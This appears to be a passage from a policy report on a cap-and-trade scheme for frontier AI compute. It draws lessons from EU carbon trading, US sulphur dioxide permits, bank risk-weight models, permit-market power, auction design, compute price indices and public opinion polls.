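A surplus of permits doesn't prove that the cap was too loose from the start. If companies emit 98 tonnes with permits for 100, they may have planned to emit 98 all along, or planned to emit 105 and cut 7 because permits were expensive. A regulator needs a good estimate of what companies would have emitted without the scheme to tell which happened. European regulators barely had one in 2005, and a compute regulator would have the same trouble, because developers' plans for chips and training runs are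 secret and change every few months.

The caps for the second period were tighter, but the 2008 financial crisis cut industrial output and therefore emissions. Companies could also use cheap credits from projects outside Europe. By 2013 they held about 2 billion surplus permits, roughly a year's worth of emissions, and the price sometimes fell below €5.

The EU responded with the Market Stability Reserve, which started in January 2019. Every year the European Commission publishes the number of permits in circulation. If the number is too high, the reserve takes in permits that governments would otherwise have auctioned. At first it took in 24 percent of the number in circulation, or 360 million permits if the number were 1.5 billion. If the number falls below 400 million, the reserve releases 100 million. Unlike the price collar in Roberts and Spence's theory, this rule depends on the surplus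 rather than the price.

The price began rising before the reserve opened, once traders knew it was coming, and it passed €100 in February 2023. By 2024, according to the Commission, emissions from the power plants and factories in the scheme were about half their 2005 level. The carbon price, subsidies for wind and solar power, expensive gas and weak industrial demand all contributed, but the total fall doesn't show how much each did.

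The reserve has made the cap harder to state. Since 2023 the EU has cancelled many of the permits in it, so the total that companies may emit over the years depends on how many permits they hold from year to year. Outsiders can follow the rule from published figures, but the yearly cut in the cap is no longer the whole rule.

### Missing tax and stolen permits

The most expensive fraud in the European permit market was a value-added tax fraud that had nothing to do with emissions. In 2008 and 2009, criminals bought permits from sellers in other EU countries without paying the tax, then resold them at home with the tax added. They were supposed to pass the tax to the government but disappeared with it instead. At a rate of 20 percent, the tax on €1.5 million worth of permits was €300,000. Permits suited this fraud well because they existed only as computer entries, and a trader could buy and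 sell millions of euros' worth in minutes.

Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated the loss from the tax fraud at about €5 billion and thought that fraud accounted for up to 90 percent of trading in some countries. Heavy trading was therefore not a reliable sign that the market was succeeding. The permits were genuine, and the fraud didn't change how much anyone was allowed to emit. Governments stopped it by exempting permits from the tax or making the buyer pay it directly to the state.

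In January 2011, hackers got into accounts in several national registries, including the Czech one, and stole about 2 million permits worth roughly €30 million. The European Commission suspended transfers across the EU and let each country reopen its registry only after it had met minimum security standards. In 2012 a single EU registry replaced the national ones. A second person now had to approve many transfers, and a delay gave the owner time to object. The EU also decided that someone who had bought a stolen permit in good faith could keep it, so that buyers would not have to investigate the history of every permit.

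A compute registry could be much smaller and safer. With ten developers and perhaps a few hundred trades a year, officials could telephone both sides before every transfer. The regulator could also keep out brokers and speculators, though the market would lose whatever trading they added. But each permit would be worth far more. At the $10 million price used in earlier examples, three stolen compute permits would be worth as much as everything the hackers took in 2011.

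### A market that the courts closed

The sulphur dioxide market overcame its technical problems, but legal problems ended it. By the late 1990s, the evidence about fine particles justified a lower cap. Regulators could see from the daily permit price what another ton of reduction would cost, but the 1990 law gave EPA no power to change the cap in response.

President George W. Bush proposed a law to lower the cap, but Congress didn't pass it. EPA then tried to do the same with a rule in 2005. Plants in many eastern states would have to hand in three permits for each ton instead of one, in effect cutting the cap by two-thirds. The price, which had been below $300 in 2004, passed $1,200 in 2005. Two hurricanes and damage to the railway lines that carried low-sulphur coal also pushed it up. EPA looked into the spike and found that the price had temporarily risen well beyond what its own projections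 of supply and demand could explain.

North Carolina, other states and several power companies sued. The states pointed out that the Clean Air Act requires each state to stop its pollution from spoiling another's air, but the new rule let a plant upwind of North Carolina keep polluting by buying permits from anywhere. In July 2008 a federal appeals court agreed. The price of a permit fell from $315 to $115 in one day. EPA's replacement rule in 2011 sharply restricted trade between states, and at the 2012 auction a permit sold for 56 cents.

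Air quality did not worsen as a result, because other regulations took over and emissions in 2010 were already far below the old cap. But companies that had cut their pollution early and saved their permits lost out. Developers deciding whether to buy compute permits would remember this, and if they expected a court or a new president to cancel the scheme, they would pay little for a ten-year permit.

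| What went wrong | Who noticed | When the rule changed |
|---|---|---|
| Faked coal tests in China | Environment ministry's inspectors | Higher fines came almost three years after the first public case |
| Loose cap, then price spike, in Los Angeles | The air district warned of the shortage, and anyone could see the price | 11 months after the spike began |
| Europe's first surplus | Traders, from the first audited emissions | About 20 months later, with the next trading period |
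| Europe's second surplus | Traders and regulators, from the price | About ten years after the financial crisis |
| Value-added-tax fraud | Tax authorities and police | Some countries acted in mid-2009, and EU law followed in March 2010 |
| Stolen permits | The companies that lost them | Transfers stopped within days, and a new registry opened in 2012 |
| Sulphur dioxide trading that ignored the wind | States downwind | The court ruled two years after the lawsuit, and a new rule took three more |

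The thefts got the quickest response because the victims knew at once what they had lost. A surplus, by contrast, benefits every company with spare permits, and the people who breathe the extra pollution, or live with the extra risk, mostly don't know the surplus exists. That is a reason to build a correction like Europe's reserve into a compute scheme from the start, before anyone has surplus permits to defend.

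### How risk weights lower a bank's capital

Christoph's design for AI would multiply each company's compute by a judgment about how dangerous the company is. None of these pollution markets adjusted emissions this way, and the nearest precedent is in banking.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the international Basel rules, the basic requirement is 8 percent of "risk-weighted assets". A €100 loan needs €8 of capital if its risk weight is 100 percent, and €4 if its weight is 50 percent. Banks usually want to hold less capital because it costs them more than borrowed money, so a lower weight saves them money, as a lower multiplier would for an AI developer.

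The first Basel rules put loans into a few broad classes, each with a fixed weight. Nearly all business loans had a weight of 100 percent, whether the borrower was financially sound or close to failing. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks calculate weights with their own models if the supervisor approved them. The main input was the bank's estimate of how likely the borrower was to default within a year.

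Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how German banks used this freedom after 2007. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its required capital for some loans but not for others. Often the same company had borrowed from two such banks, and both had to estimate the chance that it would default. For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22 to 29 percent lower when it affected the bank's required capital. This reduced the required capital for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

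The loans with the lower estimates weren't safer. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) reported in an earlier version of their paper that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew about the risk. If they had used actual default rates, the rules would have required them to hold €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 percent.

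Banks' risk estimates were lowest where low estimates benefited the bank most, for instance when it was short of capital. Banks don't seem to have altered old figures. When a group of existing loans moved to the new system, its estimates barely changed. The gap came mainly from loans made after the reform, so perhaps the staff who built and used the models gradually learned which estimates their bank preferred, and an auditor looking for falsified numbers might have found none.

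In the United States, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 very large banks that had shares in the same loans. Banks with less capital reported less risk. The estimated probability of default could differ by a percentage point between a bank with little capital and one with plenty, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33 percent.

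The link between low capital and low reported risk remained when Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time, which removes any lasting difference in how optimistic banks' managers are. The link was stronger for borrowers about whom little was public, where banks had more room for judgment. The weaker banks' risk estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on their own loans.

Disagreement between estimates is not always a sign of cheating. Firestone and Rezende, in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (2013), found that nine large American banks gave very different estimates for the same loans, but that only a few of the banks were consistently higher or lower than the rest. Honest evaluators of AI models would probably disagree at least as much. A developer that could choose its evaluator would pick the one with the lowest figure, which would bias the reported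 figures downward even if every evaluator was honest.

### Why regulators added a floor

The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, still let banks use their own models, but in December 2017 it agreed on an "output floor". A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the standard weights that apply to banks without models. The total it uses can't be less than 72.5 percent of the standard total. The Committee wanted to stop banks with similar loans from reporting very different amounts of risk.

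Suppose a bank has a single loan of €100 with a standard weight of 100 percent. If its model gives a weight of 40 percent, the bank would need €3.20 of capital without the floor and €5.80 with it. The floor limits how much the bank can gain from a low modelled weight, but it doesn't stop the model from understating the risk.

Because the floor applies to the bank's total, it can miss a very low figure for one group of loans. Say a bank has two groups of loans, each with a standard total of €100 million. Its models put one at €40 million and the other at €105 million. The sum is €145 million, which meets the floor of 72.5 percent of the standard €200 million, so the first group keeps its very low figure.

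A floor also weakens a bank's incentive to make safer loans. Once the bank reaches the floor, safer loans no longer reduce the capital it needs unless the standard weights also reflect the lower risk. Regulators accepted this drawback because they trusted the models less than they had in 2004. They have also been slow to impose the floor, since on the Committee's current timetable the full 72.5 percent applies from 2028, about twenty years after German banks began using their models.

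Behn and colleagues, in a brief for the Cato Institute, argue that Basel III, the latest set of rules, adds still more complexity and that simpler, more transparent rules would do more for stability. They don't weigh the harm from the bias against the benefits of risk-based weights, such as cheaper credit for safe borrowers, so their findings don't prove that the old fixed weights were better overall. The findings do show that the largest banks gained, because only they could afford to build the models, and they increased their lending by about 9 percent compared with the rest.

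A floor of this kind is easy to add to compute permits. If every developer starts with a standard multiplier of 1 and its adjusted total can't fall below 72.5 percent of the standard one, then 100 permits can never cover more than about 138 units of compute. Anyone can calculate that limit without seeing any safety assessments. Without a floor, an error as large as the one in Germany would let 100 permits cover 176 units instead of the 100 the regulator had intended.

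### What carries over to compute

The sulphur dioxide market worked because a machine measured the pollution directly and the owner couldn't easily falsify its readings. Nothing like it exists yet for compute, though counting chips comes closest. A cap on capability research would rely on developers' descriptions of their own work, so the Chinese coal tests and the German bank models are better guides to how it would perform. In both cases the reported figure moved, gradually or suddenly, in the direction that saved money.

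The bank studies might make risk multipliers look easier to check than they would be for AI. Behn and colleagues could detect the bias because thousands of companies borrow and some default every year. If a model puts the chance of default at 0.4 percent and 1 percent of borrowers default, the model was wrong. AI catastrophes are too rare to check estimates this way. A developer with a true risk of one in 500 and one with a risk of one in 1,000 would almost certainly have identical records after ten years, though the first should need twice as many permits. Evaluators could test multipliers against smaller events, such as how often people get past a model's safeguards, but nobody knows how closely these track the large risks.

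Christoph's independent evaluators would have less reason to bias their figures than a bank does when it rates its own loans. But they would still depend on the developer for much of their evidence, and bank supervisors, who were also independent, approved the banks' risk models.

Frontier AI also has only a handful of companies, whereas the pollution markets covered hundreds or thousands of sites. This makes inspection easier, and the regulator could know every large data centre by name. But having so few companies rules out the kind of study that gave the most convincing result for RECLAIM, in which Fowlie and colleagues matched hundreds of facilities with similar ones outside the programme. If a compute cap covered all five or six frontier developers, no similar company would be left for comparison, and judging the cap's effect would depend on forecasts of what the developers would have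 done without it.

A power plant that switched to cleaner coal needed fewer permits and did less harm, but better training methods loosen a compute cap, because developers can train more capable models with the same compute. The power to tighten the cap, which the EPA lacked, therefore matters more for compute than it did for coal. The law would have to grant that power clearly at the start, because the courts may not let a regulator claim it later.

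Any correction to the cap would also have to be quick. The fastest one in these examples, in Los Angeles, took 11 months during an emergency. Gan assumes a takeoff period of 18 months for racing labs, and even a race that took twice as long would end long before a correction as slow as Europe's reserve.

Finally, RECLAIM divided its area into a coastal zone, where pollution did more damage, and an inland zone. Inland facilities could buy credits from either zone, but coastal ones could buy only from each other, so trade could move pollution away from the coast but never toward it. A compute regulator could do something similar by issuing one kind of permit for very large training runs and another for everything else. Developers could use large-run permits for smaller runs, but could not use the other permits for very large runs. Trade could then never increase the total compute in the largest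 runs, although a single company could still buy enough large-run permits for one enormous run.

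## Trading among a few large firms

A market in frontier compute permits might have between three and ten buyers. Each company would know that its own trades can move the price, an ability economists call market power. Using that power can waste much of the money that trading is supposed to save and make the permit price misleading, but it can't break the cap, because trading doesn't create permits.

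### Why the first allocation matters

*Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1982; final version 1984) models a market in which one company can influence the price. Suppose that without a limit, a large developer would use 10 units of compute and a group of small developers would together use another 10, and that the cap is 12. Giving up q units costs either side q²/2, so the last unit given up costs q. In a competitive market, each side would give up 4 units and use 6, and a permit would cost 4.

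Suppose the regulator gives the large developer all 12 permits. If it sells x of them, the small developers have to give up 10 − x units, so the price is 10 − x. Selling another permit lowers the price of all the others, so it adds 10 − 2x to revenue. It also means giving up another unit of compute, which costs x − 2. The large developer stops selling when the added revenue equals the added cost, at x = 4, and the price is 6. It earns 24 from sales and loses 2 by cutting its own use, for a net gain of 22. Selling 6 permits at the competitive price would have given it a net gain of 16.

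If the large developer receives no permits, it holds back as a buyer instead.

| Permits the large developer receives | What it trades | Price | Its compute | Small developers' compute | Total cost of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Sells 4, compared with 6 in a competitive market | 6 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | Nothing | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| 0 | Buys 4, compared with 6 in a competitive market | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 |

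The problem disappears only if the large developer starts with exactly the 6 permits it would hold after trading in a competitive market. But to choose that number, the regulator has to know the developers' costs, and permits were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

If companies can save permits, giving the largest one too many does more harm than giving it too few. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) gives an example in which companies use up a stock of saved permits over several years. If one large company owns the whole stock, the starting price is 55 percent above the competitive level and total costs are 28 percent higher. If it owns none, the starting price is about 4 percent below the competitive level and total costs are 7 percent higher. In that case, the large company can't hold the price down for long, because the other companies know it will need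 more permits later and save some to sell to it.

That suggests erring on the side of giving the largest developer too few permits, but this has a drawback. In an experiment described in *What Can Laboratory Experiments Teach Us About Emissions Permit Market Design?* (Cason, 2010), traders who started with few permits, and so had to buy more, tended to break the rules more often.

### When every trader is large

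In Hahn's model, one large company trades with small ones that take the price as given. Frontier AI might have no small traders, and economic theory is less helpful in that case. Montero considers two identical large companies, one with all the permits it could use and the other with none. If there are almost no small traders, the usual extension of Hahn's model predicts that the two companies hardly trade, and that the cuts cost twice as much as they would if the companies had bargained. Montero finds this unreasonable because two companies with so much to gain would probably talk to each other.

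A model by Malueg and Yates gives a more plausible result. Each company tells a market maker how many permits it would buy or sell at each price. The companies trade less than they would in a competitive market, but still a significant amount, and the gap shrinks as the number of companies rises. However, the model lets each company adjust only one number in its offer. Montero expects that more freedom would allow many outcomes, including the competitive one, so the theory wouldn't help much in predicting what five AI developers would do.

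Evidence from real markets is also inconclusive. Four companies received 43 percent of the American sulphur dioxide permits for 1995 to 1999, yet the two studies that Montero reviews found no sign that they manipulated the market. But neither study compared permit prices directly with the cost of cutting pollution, and the four companies traded with many smaller ones. A market for water pollution permits on Wisconsin's Fox River, which had few traders, was supposed to save up to $7 million a year but produced only one trade. Godby (1997) notes in *The Effect of Market Power in Emission Permit Markets* that the market's unusually restrictive trading rules may have been the reason.

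### Hoarding permits to keep them from rivals

Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, identified another danger. A company may hoard permits to create a shortage, which raises its rivals' costs and lets it earn more from its own product.

Carlén (2002), in *Exclusionary Manipulation of Carbon Permit Markets*, represents this as an extra value the company gets from each permit it keeps. Suppose again that the large developer in the example starts with all 12 permits. If keeping a permit from its rivals is worth an extra 3, the developer sells three permits instead of four, and the price rises to 7. If the extra value is 10, the developer sells none, uses 10 permits and leaves 2 idle, and its rivals can't use any compute.

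The right initial allocation doesn't prevent this. Starting the developer with 6 permits removed the problem in Hahn's model, but if the extra value is 3, the developer still buys one more permit at a price of 5.

For an electricity company, the extra value of hoarding permits depends on how much the shortage raises the price of power, and Carlén calls the conditions for this rather restrictive. AI developers may have a stronger reason to hoard. In Gan's model of the race, any chance of winning that one lab loses goes to the others, so a developer could gain by keeping permits from a rival even if this never raised the price of an AI product.

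Outsiders may not be able to tell from trading records whether a company is hoarding permits to exclude rivals. A company that restricts its output to raise the product price also needs fewer permits, so it has more to sell. In Montero's numerical example, this and a related effect exactly cancel the reason to hoard, and the company trades as many permits as it would have without any power over the product market. A public register could show that a developer had left 20 permits unused, but not whether it did so to slow the race or to hold back its rivals.

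### Market power in the laboratory

Economists have tested permit markets by having people, usually students, play the companies. The experimenters tell each player what a permit is worth to their company and pay the players according to their profits. Because the experimenters set these values, they can calculate the competitive price and compare it with the prices at which players trade.

Most of the experiments on market power used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can post offers at any time and a trade happens whenever two offers match, so prices can differ between trades. Early experiments by Vernon Smith suggested that this kind of market limits even a monopolist's power to raise the price. Ledyard and Szakaly-Moore, in *Designing Organizations for Trading Pollution Rights*, tested organised trading and a revenue-neutral auction, both with and without competition. According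 to Godby, their results supported Smith's to a lesser degree, but all these experiments used the same set of costs and values, so the results may depend on those particular numbers.

In Godby's experiment, first reported in *Strategic Manipulation of Pollution Permit Markets* (Brown-Kruse, Elliott and Godby, 1995), one dominant company and ten small ones traded ten permits. The dominant company started with either all of the permits or none, and the price of the final product was either fixed or depended on how much the companies produced. In ten of the twelve sessions, permit prices reached or passed the levels predicted if the dominant company manipulated the market.

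The table shows three sessions in which the dominant company started with every permit and could also influence the product price. Prices are in laboratory dollars.

| | Permit price | Permits the dominant company kept |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted with full competition | 105 | 6 or 7 |
| Predicted with exclusion | 180 | 9 |
| First session, average | 119 | 5.6 |
| Second session, average | 313 | 7.8 |
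| Third session, average | 142 | 6.6 |

All three prices were above the competitive level, but the dominant company hoarded far fewer permits than the theory of exclusion predicts. The prices also differed so much under identical rules that the results must have depended heavily on who was playing. Godby (2002) still concludes in *Market Power in Laboratory Emission Permit Markets* that introducing permit trading can reduce efficiency when one company dominates both the permit market and the product market.

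Carlén thought the timing in these experiments was unrealistic. The players had to settle their final permit holdings before they knew the price of the product, whereas power companies can usually produce and sell electricity first and hand over permits later. He repeated the test with the same total costs and values, but with the later deadline and a double auction for the product as well. In the later rounds, prices and permit holdings were near competitive levels, although the dominant company held back some electricity. He changed more than one thing, so it isn't clear which change made the difference.

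If the deadline was the reason, a regulator could make hoarding less effective by collecting compute permits at the end of the year instead of before each training run. But it would then lose the chance to stop a run that had no permits. A small developer might also be afraid to start a large run without knowing whether it could buy the permits later.

Carlén also interprets the 24 markets in *Can Double Auctions Control Monopoly and Monopsony Power in Emissions Trading Markets?* (Muller, Mestelman and colleagues, 2002) as showing that permits can end up with the companies that value them most even when one trader dominates. This may be because a large seller in a double auction can charge each buyer a different price. The seller then has less reason to hold permits back, but it keeps more of the gains from trade, and outsiders see a range of prices instead of one.

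### Bad auctions and secret agreements

An auction can also fail because of its rules. In the early American sulphur dioxide auctions, each winning buyer paid its own bid, and the seller with the lowest asking price received the highest bidder's money. Suppose two buyers bid 10 and 7, and two sellers need at least 5 and 6. If both sellers honestly ask for their minimum, the one asking 5 gets 10 and the one asking 6 gets 7. The seller who needs 6 can get 10 instead by asking 4, so the other might then ask 3.

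Cason and Plott tested these rules in 1996 against a uniform-price auction, in which everyone trades at one price. As Cason reports, sellers quickly learned to ask for much less than their permits were worth. Prices were lower than in the uniform-price auction, reflected costs less accurately and adjusted more slowly. The General Accounting Office recommended changing EPA's actual auction, partly because of such experiments, but EPA kept the rules. Between 2003 and 2009, almost nobody except EPA sold permits there.

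Secret agreements are a bigger worry when there are only a few bidders. In *Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits* (2009), Dallas Burtraw, Charles Holt and colleagues compared two kinds of sealed-bid auction with a "clock" auction, in which the price rises in rounds until bidders want no more permits than are for sale. The clock auction raised the least money, whether or not bidders could talk beforehand. To collude in it, bidders only had to agree to ask for fewer permits, while in the sealed-bid auctions they had to agree on price as well.

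Holt and several colleagues also used experiments to design the auction for the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, the carbon market of the north-eastern states. They recommended sealed bids, one price for all winners and a reserve price below which permits stay unsold. The states adopted all three and hold auctions every three months. They also bar any bidder from buying more than 25% of the permits in one auction.

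These experiments are better at finding bad rules than at proving that a rule is safe. If students playing for a few dollars can exploit a rule within an hour, a company with billions at stake will probably find the same trick. But a rule that works with students could fail against specialists who have months to study it. Laboratory players also can't lobby the regulator, buy a rival or develop an understanding with competitors over several years, and they don't believe that the winner will control the most powerful technology in history.

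### Rules for a small market

A sealed-bid auction with a uniform price is a sensible starting point, because outsiders can understand it and the regulator can publish one price. But a large developer can reduce its costs by not bidding. Suppose the regulator auctions the 12 permits in the earlier example. With honest bids, the price is 4 and the large developer spends 24 on permits. If it doesn't bid, the small developers buy all 12, and it can then buy 4 from them at 2 each. Including the cost of using less compute, its total cost falls from 32 to 26. The regulator also loses at least half its revenue, because the small developers wouldn't pay more per permit than the resale price they expect, which is 2.

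A reserve price of 4 prevents this. The small developers would buy only 6 permits at that price, so the large developer would have to bid in the auction for the rest. The regulator has to estimate the right reserve price, but even a price that is somewhat too low reduces the gain from staying away.

Montero's more precise solution refunds part of each company's payment, so that its final bill equals the cost its purchase imposes on the others. Every company then does best by bidding honestly. He simulated this for two wastewater plants and three pulp and paper mills on a Chilean river, a market about as small as the one for frontier AI. Total costs were $6.2 million a year, compared with $11.7 million under a uniform standard. But the refunds ranged from $38 for one wastewater plant to $577,913 for one mill. A compute regulator would struggle to explain to the public why a giant AI company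 deserved a much larger refund than its small rival.

A limit on holdings is easier to explain. In the earlier example, one of three labs bought half of its rivals' permits and went from 50 to 100. If no lab could hold more than 40 percent of the permits, that lab would have had to stop at 60. The limit has to count permits a lab has already used that year, or the lab could buy some, use them and buy more. It also has to count permits held by the lab's subsidiaries and partners. With a public register, anyone could check the main figures. But with only three labs, a limit of one-third would leave no room for trade, and the scheme would become an equal limit on each lab.

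Use-it-or-lose-it rules only partly prevent hoarding. If permits expire every December, a company can't stockpile them from year to year, but it can still keep them from rivals until it is too late to start a large run. It can also "use" spare permits by running pointless jobs on idle chips. The regulator could instead require companies to offer unused permits for sale by June. That would make hoarding harder, but it would also stop a cautious lab from slowing the race by leaving its permits unused.

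Expiry dates can also make prices jump. In an experiment by Carlson and colleagues for the Los Angeles market, prices soared or crashed when every permit expired on the same day. Prices were much steadier when half the permits expired in June and half in December, and the regulator adopted this design after seeing results from just two sessions. The real market still had a price spike in 2000, so overlapping dates can't make up for a serious shortage.

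Publishing every trade helps outsiders but can also help companies collude. If three developers secretly agree to buy no more than 20 permits each, they can use an immediate public record to see who cheated. The record could also reveal that a developer was preparing a large run. A reasonable compromise would be to publish prices and quantities at once and the companies' names a few months later, while the regulator sees everything immediately. Companies would also have to report side deals, because a developer might sell permits cheaply to a cloud company in return for a discount on chips, making the published price meaningless.

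A reserve of permits for new companies protects them if established companies refuse to sell. The sulphur dioxide programme held back about 2.8 percent of its permits for public auction, mainly to give the new market an early price. A compute regulator could hold back perhaps 5 or 10 percent for entrants. But an entrant might sell its permits to the market leader, or be the leader's subsidiary. The regulator could ban resale for the first year, although this would leave some permits idle if an entrant failed. It could also publish who qualified, so that the public could see whether the reserve was bringing in new companies.

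### What the price of chip time shows

Even without permits, a reliable price for chip time was hard to find in 2026. Semafor reported in May that the hourly cost of renting Nvidia's Blackwell chips had doubled since February. The price of the older H100 had risen 63 percent in a month, according to the data company Ornn.

The exchange groups CME and Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) plan to offer compute futures, which would let companies fix the price of chip time in advance. CME would use a price index from the startup Silicon Data, while ICE has a deal with another startup, Ornn. Both startups' indices track rental prices for popular AI chips. But Semafor reports that neither startup can see the private contracts of the biggest companies, such as Google and Meta. They rely instead on smaller cloud companies' spot prices, which tend to be more volatile.

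Even the spot market for compute is opaque. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* describes informal brokers who offer spare capacity through WhatsApp and Telegram. Rentals also differ by chip type, location and length. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a plan for auctions that could handle these differences, for example by letting a buyer accept either fewer hours on newer chips or more hours on H100s. Permits in a common unit would be simpler to trade because they would all be identical.

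In August the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission asked for public comment on compute derivatives, including the risk of manipulation, according to Reuters. It might look at who owns the indices. Hindustan Times reports that the trading firms DRW and Jump Trading have invested in Silicon Data and set up teams to trade compute. That doesn't show wrongdoing, but a firm shouldn't be able to influence an index that determines its profits. CME and ICE were still waiting for regulatory approval of their contracts in October, and it is unclear whether either has launched them since. Smaller private contracts already exist, and an exchange in Bermuda offers compute futures.

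Futures on compute permits would be much easier to manipulate. Suppose the futures are based on the average price of the 20 permits sold in a month. A company could overpay by $4 million for each of five permits, which would cost it $20 million and raise the average by $1 million. If it also held futures on 100 permits, it would gain $100 million on them. A regulator could reduce the danger by basing the futures on the price in its own auction, where more permits would be for sale, or it could ban futures.

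The price of a permit also differs from the price of chip time. Suppose chips can supply 100 units of compute, and developers would pay $4 for the hundredth unit and $5 for the ninetieth. Without a cap, chip time rents for $4 a unit. If the regulator then issues 90 permits, some chips sit idle, and their owners cut the rent until it barely covers running costs, say $1. The ninetieth unit is still worth $5 to a developer, so a permit is worth the remaining $4. If a shortage later leaves only enough chips for 85 units, the rent rises to about $5.50 and permits become worthless.

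A high rental price therefore doesn't show that the cap is binding, and may mean that it isn't. Outsiders need both the rental price and the permit price to tell what the last unit of compute is worth to the companies that use it. An index of chip rents could also help an auditor examine a deal that combines chip time and permits. If the package costs $5 a unit and similar chips rent for $1, the buyer is paying about $4 for the permit.

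The current indices are least useful for estimating what frontier developers would pay for permits. Much of these developers' compute comes from their own data centres or from private contracts, and a rental price from a small cloud company doesn't include the value of staying ahead of a rival. If that value is large, permits could cost far more than an estimate based on today's chip prices.

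## What the public understands and supports

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. But the pollsters who found this reported no questions about compute permits, a compute tax or a cap on total compute. The best evidence on how people might react to those tools comes from climate policy, where governments have argued over bans, taxes and tradable permits for decades.

### What people want done about AI

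In a poll published in October by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In February, 63 percent said "too quickly" in a Pew poll (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Pew also let people answer "not sure", so the two polls aren't quite comparable, but they give no sign that the attack on Hugging Face in July made many more people want a slower pace.

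Few people want AI to stop. A September survey of 2,051 adults, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most wanted slower development but also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A national cap on compute might force them to choose between these goals. When Gallup posed a similar choice, 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development, and 9 percent preferred speed. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that voters also chose rules when the question mentioned losing America's lead. Neither result shows which rules people had in mind.

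The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, came closer to comparing kinds of rules in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels in June and had them choose between pairs of policies.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
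| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |

The ban would cover systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. It got 63 percent support when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21 percent when the alternative was safety standards. A poll that offered a compute cap or nothing would probably find a large majority for the cap too, but we would learn little from it about whether people prefer a cap to a tax.

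The questions in these polls that come closest to a limit on compute are about data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 percent preferred a local ban to allowing data centres with no AI rules, but only 38 percent preferred a ban to allowing them with safety rules. People may also oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills, so these answers don't show support for a national cap.

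A permit scheme needs someone to run it, and voters seem divided about who that should be. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 28 percent of registered voters wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26 percent chose state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Together, the last three make up 61 percent, so the disagreement is mostly about which part of government should be in charge. That total is almost the same as the 62 percent who preferred government-led standards to company-led ones in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

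Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. The preference for government over companies was about a quarter as large, and Brazilians slightly preferred to let companies regulate themselves.

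The preference for international rules did not appear in China or the United States, the two countries that matter most for a compute treaty. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. But the experiment didn't cover the training of frontier models, which people may see as more of a shared danger than AI in the workplace.

### How many people knew what "cap and trade" meant

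In May 2009, when Congress was debating a carbon market, Rasmussen Reports asked 1,000 likely voters whether cap-and-trade legislation dealt with health care, the environment or Wall Street (*Toplines*, 2009). Twenty-four percent correctly chose the environment, 29 percent chose Wall Street, 17 percent chose health care, and 30 percent weren't sure. Of those who gave an answer, 34 percent were right, about what random guessing would produce.

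Pew Research Center's *Cap & Trade* reports a similar result from the same debate. Only 23 percent of respondents correctly linked the term "cap and trade" to energy and the environment, and about half said they didn't know. Yet when Pew described a programme that would limit carbon dioxide emissions and make companies pay for them, even if energy prices rose, 50 percent were in favour and 39 percent against. The description, as Pew reports it, didn't mention trading.

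People who had heard a lot about cap and trade opposed it two to one. They may have turned against it as they learned more, but Republicans were also more likely to have heard about it, so perhaps its opponents were paying more attention.

Both polls tested whether people recognised the subject of cap and trade, which is much easier than understanding how it works. Someone could know that it was about pollution and still think that a company that buys permits raises total pollution. "Compute permit" would be even harder to understand, because many people don't know what compute is.

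### Support for bans, taxes and tradable quotas

The largest comparison of climate policies comes from a survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries in 2021 and 2022. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2024) analysed the questions on national policies. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) used questions on global policies from the same survey. The table combines their results for high-income countries.

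| Policy | Support |
|---|---|
| Tax on fossil fuels, with no stated use for the money | 36% |
| Carbon tax, with equal cash payments to everyone | 37% |
| Carbon tax, with cash for the poorest households | 54% |
| Carbon tax, with the money spent on environmental infrastructure | 63% |
| Ban on combustion-engine cars | 43% |
| Ban on polluting cars in city centres | 60% |
| Global carbon tax that funds a basic income | 36% |
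| Global carbon budget, divided into tradable national shares | 64% |

Across the policies in the survey, around a third of people were neither for nor against, so 37 percent support doesn't mean 63 percent were opposed.

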